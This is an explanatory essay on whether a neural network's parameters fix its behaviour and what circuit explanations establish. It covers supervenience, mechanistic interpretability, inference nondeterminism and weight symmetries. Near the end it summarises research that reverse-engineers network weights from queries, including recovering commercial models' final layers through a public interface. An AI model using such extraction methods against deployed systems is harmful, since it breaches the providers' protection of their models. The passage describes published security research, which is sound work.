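# Whether a neural network's parameters fix its behaviour, and what circuit explanations establish

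## What does it mean to say that parameters fix behaviour, or that a circuit explains it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a chain of simple steps. In the university lecture notes *Deep Feedforward Networks*, Kang writes such a function as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. Most parameters are weights, which multiply a value as it passes between parts of the network. The others are biases, which shift a total up or down. Researchers often call all of them "weights". The architecture specifies how many parts f has, how they connect and which operation each one performs.

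Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, and training sets its parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how this works in large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The parameters start at random values. The model then predicts the next word of some text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. Training repeats this step trillions of times. It may set billions or even trillions of parameters, and nobody chooses their values.

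Networks are usually built in layers. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the whole function as a series of nested functions, fn(…f2(f1(x))), in which each smaller function is a layer that passes its results to the next. The last layer gives the output, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and the number a unit produces for a particular input is its activation. A forward pass is one complete calculation from input to output. After training, the parameters stay the same from one forward pass to the next, while the activations change with the input. The network's behaviour is the set of outputs it gives over some stated set of inputs.

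### A network with nine parameters

All of this fits into a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 ("off") or 1 ("on"), two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max{0, z}. The nine parameters are the four weights into the hidden units (all 1), the two hidden biases (0 and −1), the two weights into the output (1 and −2) and the output bias (0). In *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, Cinar and Gaussier (2020) reproduce the same hidden layer from a standard textbook, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning*. The network has only four possible inputs, so a four-row table can list its entire behaviour.

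| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The ReLU changes only one value in the table, turning x1 + x2 − 1 from −1 into 0 in the first row. Without it, the output would be 2 − (x1 + x2), which gives 2, 1, 1, 0 down the table and is no longer XOR.

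We can ask two questions about this network. The first is whether the architecture, the nine parameters and an input together determine the output y. The second is whether a sentence such as "h2 detects that both inputs are on and cancels the signal" explains the network's behaviour. A person could check every row of the table by hand and still wonder about the second question, or find the sentence illuminating without having checked any arithmetic.

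### Supervenience, or what "fixing" means

Philosophers say that a set of properties A supervenes on a set of properties B when no two things can differ in A without also differing in B. This is the same as saying that B fixes A, since two things with exactly the same B properties must then have the same A properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules, but it can have a different price or painter.

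For the XOR network, A is the output column and B is the list of nine parameters, with the architecture and the set of inputs held constant. If two such networks have different output columns, they must differ in at least one parameter.

The word "cannot" in the definition carries a good deal of weight, and it comes in different strengths. By a law of physics, two metals cannot differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia's authors take this law to be one that could have been otherwise, so that the "cannot" holds only given the laws of nature. With the formula y = f(x; θ) the "cannot" is mathematical, because the same sum on the same numbers has one answer. (A network running on a real computer, as part of a product, raises further questions about what else has to stay the same.)

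Supervenience can also hold in only one direction, and most people who use the word intend it that way. The output supervenes on the hidden activations h1 and h2, since no two rows differ in y without differing in at least one of them. But the hidden activations do not supervene on the output, because the first and last rows both give y = 0 with different hidden values, (0, 0) and (2, 1). The definition likewise allows two different lists of parameters to produce the same output column.

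Supervenience does not imply identity. The volume and surface area of a perfect sphere each supervene on the other, but they are different quantities.

Supervenience is also not enough for reduction, the claim that A-properties are just B-properties, or that A can be derived from B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, everyone agrees that reduction requires supervenience, but there is dispute over what else it requires. If reduction requires a single B-property that guarantees the A-property, supervenience can hold without reduction. For example, "being both P and Q" supervenes on the pair P and Q, though neither alone guarantees it. Similarly, none of the XOR network's nine parameters alone makes it an XOR network, though all nine together do. Whether "all nine together" counts as one B-property depends on how freely properties can be combined, which philosophers dispute.

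A related gap, which the encyclopedia traces to Bertrand Russell, lies between particular facts and general ones. The four rows of the table are particular facts. "This network computes XOR on all its inputs" is a general fact, and it follows from the rows only if we add the premise that there are no other inputs. That premise is easy to check when there are only four inputs.

Supervenience isn't explanation. One thing supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second, whatever the reason. Karen Bennett's *Supervenience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the deliberately silly example that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt. The arithmetic cannot differ at all, so it cannot differ without a difference in Sara's clothes, but her clothes do nothing to make it true. Bennett reports wide agreement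 among philosophers that whenever one thing determines another, the second supervenes on the first, but that supervenience doesn't guarantee determination.

In the XOR network, the covariation at least has an obvious source, since the output comes from arithmetic on the parameters. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say more generally that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it. They add that complete access to those facts has not led to an understanding of the system.

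Anyone making a supervenience claim must also choose how much B includes. In Bennett's example, the shapes on a dollar bill supervene on the ink, but being a genuine dollar does not, because that also depends on who printed the bill and where. So the claim that "the parameters fix the behaviour" may be true of one thing that people call behaviour and false of another.

### Features and circuits

The second question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their behaviour by examining their internals. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the field's starting view that the learned parameters implement an algorithm, which transforms the activations step by step into an output, and that different parts of the network carry out different steps. On this view, an explanation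 needs terms for the parts, and the field's two basic ones are "feature" and "circuit".

A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to represent some property of the input or of the computation. In the XOR network, h2 is a candidate for the feature "both inputs are on", since it is 1 when they are and 0 otherwise. Saying that h2 "detects" this condition means only that it takes these values.

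The literature defines "feature" in slightly different ways. In *Zoom In*, the 2020 article by Olah and colleagues that set much of the vocabulary, features correspond to directions, meaning weighted sums of the neurons in a layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive" and defines features as units of representation that cannot be split into simpler ones.

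The difference h1 − h2 in the XOR network is a concrete example of a direction. Its values down the table are 0, 1, 1, 1, which is the property "at least one input is on". No single hidden unit has those values, but a weighted sum of the units does. Such cases are unavoidable in large networks. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, researchers who studied neurons one at a time found that many respond to several unrelated features, so a single neuron is often the wrong place to look for a feature.

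A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that is said to carry out a stated behaviour. The graph is a diagram of the network's calculation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe its nodes as the network's components, divided as finely as the researcher chooses, and its arrows as the flow of information between them. The XOR network's graph has five nodes (x1, x2, h1, h2 and y) and six arrows.

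Because of the word "stated" in that definition, two people can correctly name different circuits in the same network if they have different inputs in mind. For XOR on all four inputs, the circuit is the entire graph, since neither hidden unit can compute it alone. But if the behaviour covers only the first three rows, where at most one input is on, h2 is always 0, and the part of the graph that runs from the inputs through h1 to the output always gives the right answer. That smaller part is then a circuit too, and it is the one to choose if a circuit should be the smallest subnetwork responsible for a behaviour, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026).

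Millière and Buckner borrow an account from the philosophy of science of what would make a circuit an explanation rather than a diagram. On this account, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, the causal interactions between them, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon. The sentence about h2 at least has the right form, because it specifies a part, when that part is active, and how it affects the output. It also makes a causal claim that goes beyond the table. "Cancels the signal" implies that the output on the input (1, 1) would have been different if h2 had stayed at zero, which never happens on that input unless someone intervenes on the network.

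### Intervention and ablation

In an intervention, a researcher sets an internal value of the network by hand during a forward pass, lets the rest of the calculation run, and compares the result with the network's normal output. For example, with the input (1, 0), h2 is normally 0 and y is 1. Setting h2 to 1 gives y = 1 − 2 = −1, a value that is not in the table.

An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing its activation with zero or an average. Neuroscientists use brain lesions in a similar way, to infer what the damaged region did. Setting h2 to zero on every input leaves y = h1, so the output column becomes 0, 1, 1, 2 and only the last row changes.

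The idea behind both is the interventionist theory of causation, which Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. By this standard, h2 is a direct cause of y, but the input x1 is not, because flipping x1 while h1 and h2 are held fixed does not change y. The relation is also directional, since forcing y to equal 5 would leave h2 unchanged.

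None of these interventions changes a parameter. The formula y = f(x; θ) describes an undisturbed forward pass, and changing an activation produces outputs that the formula doesn't give for that x and θ. Researchers can also edit the parameters, which Quanta Magazine compares to extremely precise brain surgery. Editing an activation, by contrast, changes the response only temporarily.

### Marr's three levels

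The usual way to place circuits between weights and behaviour comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be analysed at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that solve it. The implementation level covers how physical material carries out those steps.

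The XOR network's task is to compute whether exactly one input is on. The algorithm might be to count the inputs that are on and subtract two if both are. The implementation is the nine parameters, the arithmetic on them, and whatever machine performs that arithmetic.

Each level of analysis supports its own explanations, some of which don't refer to the network's internals. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give an example from the task level in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. They attribute the difference to training, which rewarded the model for predicting likely text, since "30" presumably appears in writing more often than "29".

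Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels circuits belong to. Ku and colleagues put them at the implementation level, alongside the study of neural circuits in the brain, and so does *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Millière and Buckner say that mechanistic interpretability aims at the algorithmic level, because it abstracts from engineering detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign matrix multiplications and hardware to the implementation level and look for explanations above it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) likewise places recent work on trained networks at the level of representations and algorithms. It notes that some earlier authors had applied Marr's levels to the learning process instead, so that "the algorithm" meant the training procedure.

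Part of this disagreement may be about the word "circuit", which people use for both the wiring and the procedure. The arrow from h2 to y, with its weight of −2, is wiring, and it looks like implementation. "If both are on, take away two" is a step in a procedure, which a different network or a person working by hand could also follow. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the two lower levels.

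## Do the parameters fix what a network does?

The parameters alone don't fix a network's output. In the formula y = f(x; θ), the output y depends on the input x and the function f as well as the parameters θ. It is less obvious how much else has to go into the base, the set of facts that together settle the output, when the function runs on a real machine. One way to find out is to hold everything already in the base constant, look for two runs whose outputs still differ, and add whatever else differed between them.

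### Building the base

The XOR network's nine parameters don't specify what a hidden unit does with its total. Suppose we replace ReLU with a step function, which gives 1 for any positive total and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1), both hidden units now give 1, so y is 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0, although the nine parameters haven't changed. The base must therefore include the architecture, down to the operation in each unit.

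A network's output also depends on its input, and a chatbot's input includes more than what the user types, because software wraps the user's words in a template. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared GPUs, the chips that run most large networks, and found that the standard template for the Llama-3.2 language models inserts a date. Tests that ran past midnight therefore compared different inputs, even though the typed text was the same. The date alone shifted the measured disagreement between GPUs by up to 37.6%, in tests that would otherwise have shown none. This looked just like a hardware effect until the researchers used the same date in every test.

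The number format can also affect what a network does. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation that rounds each number to a limited number of significant digits. Many large networks run in BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, while FP32 uses 32 and keeps more digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared such formats across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of requests processed together. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied across the combinations with a standard deviation of up to 9% in BF16, but hardly varied in FP32.

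Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. Take a decimal format that keeps three significant digits, and let a = 1230, b = 4 and c = 4:

(a + b) + c: 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230, and 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230 again.

a + (b + c): 4 + 4 = 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

In ordinary floating point, the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study from Thinking Machines Lab that much of the later work builds on, gives a starker example, in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. It also takes eight numbers whose true sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and gets 102 different totals. A large network adds long lists of products at every layer, and programmers choose the order largely for speed.

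The last two items concern how a language model's scores become text. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the network computes a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the example of a customer-support program with four possible next tokens.

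| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To sample a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range and takes the token whose stretch contains it. At T = 1, the stretch for lookup_order ends at 0.637 and the one for escalate_case ends at 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 gives escalate_case. At T = 0.5, the stretch for lookup_order extends to 0.869, so the same draw gives lookup_order. A draw of 0.30 gives lookup_order at all three temperatures. Both the sampling rule and the draw therefore belong in the base.

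The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose whole sequence follows from a starting value, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal use this to show that a model's output can be determined even when its tokens are sampled. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights, text so far, sampling rule and generator state. They compute the same scores from the text, and therefore the same probabilities, and the same draw then picks the same token. Both copies add that token to their text and both generators move on one step, so the copies match again at the start of the next token, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the step that could fail is the one from the same text to the same scores.

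### Eighty answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero the program skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, so the seed has no effect. Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

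Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same bits every time, and a language model's forward pass typically contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues against the popular explanation here, which is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of the additions.

The variation comes from other users' requests. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server is deterministic if the full set of requests counts as the input, but not from the perspective of one user, who can't see the other requests. Thinking Machines Lab then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up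 each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new kernels were also slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 55 with them, and 42 after some improvement.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often server load changes a model's output. It tested models on 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of load, using the standard settings of a common serving program. For one model, the wording changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For another, the counts were 484 and 16. Overall accuracy varied by less than a percentage point.

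Besides batches, the server's cache is another hidden influence on a model's output. To save computation, servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time, with a fixed seed and temperature zero, through 80 multi-step tasks in which a model calls software tools. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, across ten configurations and 277,280 tokens. With reuse on, the model's run diverged from the uncached run on 36.2% to 91.2% of tasks, depending on the configuration. But when the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs matched one another exactly.

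The same experiments show why the number format should be listed separately. For one model, cached and uncached runs diverged on 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Most of the increase came from the format of the calculation rather than from the changes to the weights' values caused by rounding. When the experimenters copied the rounded values into a 16-bit file and ran them through 16-bit kernels, they couldn't distinguish the divergence from the original 16-bit level.

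Results can also depend on the hardware. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU, using an existing method that computes in FP32 to keep rounding small. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three chips. The differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale, but each mismatch affected 88% to 99% of the output numbers. With the team's own kernels, which make the order of additions depend only on the sizes of the matrices, all seven results matched bit for bit. That result covers the network's linear layers, but other parts, such as attention, could still run differently on different chips.

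Most of these differences appear only in the later decimal places. They matter when the two top-scoring tokens are nearly tied, because a small difference can then change which one scores highest. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two texts can diverge from there.

Xin and colleagues write out a complete base in one line:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt and s the seed. M is the model's code and weights, and D is the deployment, which covers the serving software, the type of GPU and how the work is divided among GPUs. T is a set of constants, chosen in advance, that determine which kernels run; it is not the temperature. B is everything about the batch, including the other requests and the state of the cache. An output is batch-invariant if changing B alone never changes y. The output then supervenes on the other five items. Xin and colleagues engineered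 a server to meet this condition and allowed only one sampling rule. On each of three models, all 512 of their outputs sampled at temperature 1 replayed bit for bit with different requests alongside and different cache states. The match holds only for one deployment and one choice of constants.

Developers disagree about the best way to take B out of the base. *LLM-42* (2026) argues against batch-invariant kernels because a single request that needs determinism forces the whole batch onto slower routines, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. It proposes generating text the fast way and then checking it against a fixed order of arithmetic. *CoRun* (2026) aims for a weaker property, position invariance, which means that a request's output stays the same when the request moves to another slot in a batch of the same size. It pads batches to keep their size constant. Xin and colleagues report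 that fixing the choice of kernels increases the time per token by 4% to 17%. These trade-offs don't affect whether the output is determined, but they explain why someone who uses a commercial chatbot usually can't hold the whole base constant.

### From the model to the system

So far, "the output" has meant both the network's scores and the text that a user sees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the two. They define a language model as a neural network that returns a probability distribution over the next token, and a language model system as software that contains such a model. Adding a rule for picking the top token is enough to turn a model into a system, and larger systems add tools, automatic prompts or several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that only systems behave, because only systems act in the world. This is too strict if behaviour just means outputs, since a distribution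 is an output. But it is a useful warning, because most capability tests measure systems, while mechanistic interpretability explains models.

Hydari and Iqbal describe the steps in an agent, a system that uses a model to take actions in a loop. In each round, the agent has a state, made up of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the available tools, and the environment (files, databases, the clock). Software turns part of this state into input text. The model and the sampling rule then produce output text, and this is the only step that uses the weights. A program reads an action from the output, such as a database query, and the environment returns a result, which goes into the next state.

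The weights alone don't fix which token the sampler picks, which tool call follows, what the tool returns, what the memory will contain next week or how another agent will reply. A difference of a few tokens can matter in practice. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, one database query selects "active" records and another selects both "active" and "pending" ones. Identical queries can also return different rows on different days, even if the random seed is fixed.

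A language model's weights, together with its architecture and the details of its arithmetic, determine the scores it would produce for every possible input text, but not which texts it will receive. Two customer-support agents with the same weights may therefore act very differently, with one issuing many refunds and the other escalating many cases, because the companies running them have different policies and customers.

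One could widen the base to include the tools, the memory and the other agents. Engineers do this when they replay an agent's run with recorded tool results instead of live ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare groups of agents to markets and flocks of birds, which are hard to understand from their individual members. Their comparison concerns how to explain a group's behaviour. When the question is what determines that behaviour, a group of programs is just a larger program with more items in its base, although the people who talk to it are hard to include.

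### Behaviour described by its meaning

Some descriptions of behaviour depend on the surroundings even when every token is the same. Suppose two copies of a model receive the question "Who is the president of the United States?", one on 19 January 2025 and the other on 21 January. With identical inputs, seeds and arithmetic, both answer "Joe Biden". Only the first has named the current president, because Donald Trump took office on 20 January. Adding the date to the prompt might help the model answer correctly, but whether it has named the current president would still depend on the actual date, since the date in the prompt could be wrong.

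Philosophers call a description narrow if whether it applies depends only on what is inside the system, and wide if it also depends on the surroundings. "Outputs the string 'Joe Biden'" is narrow, and "names the current president" is wide. "Lies" is harder to classify. Lying is usually defined as asserting something one believes is false in order to deceive. Whether a network has beliefs or intentions is disputed, but even if it does, whether its output counts as an assertion depends on the setting. The same forward pass could produce "The bridge is safe" as advice to a driver or as a line in an actor's script.

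The best-known argument that meaning is wide comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows what their "water" is made of. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth have the same internal states, but the first uses "water" to refer to H₂O and the second uses it to refer to XYZ. Putnam concluded that a speaker's internal states don't determine what their words mean, a view called externalism.

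A well-known flaw in the story is that human bodies are mostly water, so the two people can't be exact doubles. Networks avoid this problem, since two networks trained on the same text, one on each planet, could have exactly the same parameters and both answer "water" when asked what fills the lakes. If Putnam is right, their answers refer to different liquids. If, as a sceptic might say, a network's words refer to things only because of the people who write and read them, then their reference depends even more on things outside the network.

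Internalists reply that if the doubles swapped places, each would go on drinking, washing and talking just as the other had. Jerry Fodor argued in the 1980s that psychology explains behaviour by its inner causes, so it needs a kind of content that the doubles have in common, which he called narrow content. Narrow content can be defined as a rule that assigns a reference to each setting, such as H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Externalists answer that much of what we want to explain is itself wide, such as how someone found the lake or why an answer was correct. They add that narrow content is hard to put into words because the available words already have wide meanings.

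Whether the parameters fix what a network does doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. Both sides accept that the doubles produce the same words and that only one of the two "Joe Biden" answers was right. They disagree about which description belongs in an explanation, and that affects how researchers label features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a pattern of activation as a representation when it corresponds in a suitable way to features of the input data, and through them to the outside world. On that account, "the current president" could be a correct label for a feature one day and an incorrect one the next, even if no weight changed.

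### Could something new emerge in the output?

The parameters might also fail to fix the output if the network's behaviour were strongly emergent. A property of a whole is strongly emergent if it doesn't follow, even in principle, from the parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern them. (A weakly emergent property does follow, but only through a very long calculation.) The British philosopher C. D. Broad, writing in 1925, thought that chemical compounds might have strongly emergent properties, so that complete knowledge of hydrogen and oxygen separately would not let anyone deduce how water behaves.

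If an emergent law affected a neural network's output, some unit would have to take a value different from the one its inputs, weights and activation function give, because of its place in the larger network. Running the same program twice on the same machine can't rule this out, since the law might act the same way both times. A better test is to calculate each step separately from the rules of arithmetic and compare the result with what the full network produced.

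Engineers have built the tools for such a test, though for other reasons. *Hawkeye* (2026) worked out the rounding and internal precision of tensor cores, the parts of Nvidia's GPUs that multiply matrices, and used them to reproduce the GPU's results bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, refined software models of the same hardware until they matched it on batches of ten million random inputs. Both papers cover only matrix multiplication, which is one part of a forward pass, and both checked their matches on samples of inputs. But the same argument applies to the whole pass. If a step-by-step replay gives every bit of the network's output, no part of that output is left for an emergent law to determine. If some bits didn't match, engineers would look for a fault in the chip or in their model of it, and they would very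 probably find one.

The argument covers only the numbers a network computes. David Chalmers has argued that consciousness is strongly emergent, meaning that the physical facts don't entail it even though laws of nature connect the two. Someone could hold the same view of a conscious neural network without predicting any different outputs, so exact replay is not evidence for or against that view.

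### What kind of claim this is

A complete base fixes the output by construction, because F is a function and so has one value for each set of arguments. If two runs give different outputs although everything on the list matches, something is missing from the list.

This makes the claim too easy to defend, because anyone could keep it consistent with any result by adding another item to the list. In the extreme case, the list would include the timing of every core and every stray particle that flips a bit of memory, and the claim would be true but useless. The claim is informative when the list is short and someone writes it down before the test. The exact match over 277,280 tokens in *Same Request, Different Answer* is informative because the experimenters had said what they were holding constant, and that was enough to reproduce the output exactly. The other experiments showed that lists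 people had thought complete were missing items. Even a complete list doesn't guarantee that anyone can answer every general question about what the system will do.

Interpretability researchers rely on the same conditions producing the same output whenever they intervene on a network. In an ablation, they compare runs with and without a component and attribute the difference to that component, which is valid only if all other conditions are the same in both runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that observations in interpretability are exactly precise and its experiments perfectly reproducible. This is true of the mathematical function, but it is true of a run on a GPU only if the batch, cache and kernels also stay the same. A researcher who runs the intact network on 64 inputs at once and the ablated one on a single input has changed the batch size as well as the component. The resulting rounding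 error will usually be much smaller than the effect of the ablation, but perhaps not when the component does very little or when two tokens are almost tied.

No such experiment could show that a complete base fails to fix the output. If two supposedly identical runs gave different outputs, a researcher would look for an item missing from the base, as Cooper and colleagues did when the date turned up in the prompt.

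## Can networks with different parameters behave alike?

Although a complete base fixes a network's output, two networks with the same architecture and different parameters can give the same output for every input. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different lower-level states produce the same higher-level property. Their standard example is pain, which an octopus and a human might both feel although their nervous systems are very different. Philosophers also use the idea in arguments about causation. In neural networks, some cases of it follow from algebra alone.

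### Changes that make no difference

Suppose we swap the two hidden units of the XOR network:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = −2·h1 + h2

Four of the nine parameters are now different, but y is the sum of the same two terms in a different order. A layer of n hidden units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 3,628,800 for ten units. On a computer, the last digits of the output might differ, because swapping units can change the order of the additions.

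Another symmetry depends on the ReLU. If c is any positive number, then ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). We can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weight w by c, and get the same contribution to the next layer:

(w/c)·ReLU(cz) = (w/c)·c·ReLU(z) = w·ReLU(z)

For example, if c = 2 for h2, its incoming weights become 2 and 2, its bias −2 and its outgoing weight −1. On the input (1, 1), h2 is now 2 instead of 1, but it still contributes −2 to the output. Since c can be any positive number, infinitely many lists of parameters compute the same function.

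Some networks use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Tanh has no scaling symmetry, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. With n units, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which ones to flip and n! ways to order them, giving n!·2ⁿ equivalent settings, or about 3.7 billion for ten units. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, cite a 1994 proof by Fefferman that, special cases aside, tanh networks have no other symmetries.

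These changes preserve the output for every possible input, including fractions. If the behaviour covers only the four inputs in the XOR table, the parameters can vary much more:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

Here h1 is 1 only for (1, 0) and h2 is 1 only for (0, 1), so the output column is again 0, 1, 1, 0. No combination of swapping and scaling turns the original network into this one, because scaling by a positive c can't turn a weight of 1 into −1. The procedure also looks different, since the original network counts the inputs that are on and corrects for the case where both are, while this one computes |x1 − x2|. Their outputs differ at the fractional input (0.5, 0.5), where the original gives 1 and this one gives 0.

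### What outputs reveal about parameters

With fractional inputs, we can work out a good deal about the original XOR network from its outputs alone. Suppose we hold x2 at 0 and increase x1 from a negative number. The output stays at 0 until x1 reaches 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x1 reaches 1, and then falls with a slope of −1. The graph bends at 0 and 1 because h1 and h2 switch on there. The position of each bend gives the ratio of that unit's bias to its incoming weight. The change in slope, +1 at the first bend and −2 at the second, gives the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. We can't find the two weights separately, because the scaling symmetry changes them without changing their product.

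Rolnick and Körding extended this method to ReLU networks with many layers. When a network has many inputs, the points where a first-layer unit switches on form a flat surface, whose equation gives the unit's weights up to scale. A later unit's surface bends where it crosses an earlier unit's surface, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between them. Rolnick and Körding proved that if these surfaces meet in certain ways, an algorithm that only queries the network can recover its whole structure and its hidden weights, up to swapping units and rescaling their weights. In experiments on small networks, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. Adding noise to the outputs would defeat the method.

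Some weights can't be recovered from a network's behaviour. Suppose one unit is always off when a unit feeding into it is on. A slight change to the weight between them then leaves the network's output the same, because the ReLU still turns the affected total into zero. Rolnick and Körding show that networks with this kind of freedom in their weights aren't vanishingly rare among all possible ReLU networks.

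In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used a related attack to recover the last layer of two commercial OpenAI language models, Ada and Babbage, through the public interface for less than $20. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so every set of scores combines the same h patterns. Someone who collects more than h sets can calculate h and then recover the layer's weights, up to a linear change of coordinates. The attack didn't recover the earlier layers.

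### Weights that matter and weights that don't

The symmetries above leave every score unchanged. Engineers who compress models accept small changes in the scores if the model still performs well, so they can change the parameters in many more ways. One method, pruning, sets some of the weights to zero. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) rank each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations it acts on. Their method needs no retraining and works much better than ranking weights by size alone.

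The scaling symmetry may be part of the reason. If we scale h2 in the XOR network with c = 1,000, its outgoing weight shrinks from −2 to −0.002. That is by far the smallest non-zero weight in the network, but removing it still changes the last row of the table from 0 to 2, because the activation of h2 is 1,000 times larger and the product of the weight and the activation hasn't changed.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 result that engineers can remove 30% to 50% of a pretrained model's weights without retraining, but that performance collapses if they remove more. Other kinds of compression also do little harm. The 2022 method GPTQ rounded the weights of models with 175 billion parameters to three or four bits each with little loss of accuracy. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers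 of some language models, with a small amount of retraining, before accuracy on question-answering tests collapsed. But scores on such tests are usually averages, which can stay almost the same while individual answers change, as happened in Xin and colleagues' experiments with server load.

Pruning also changes what happens inside a model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared three language models before and after pruning removed up to 60% of their weights. It used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Features active on few inputs usually survived pruning better than those active on many.

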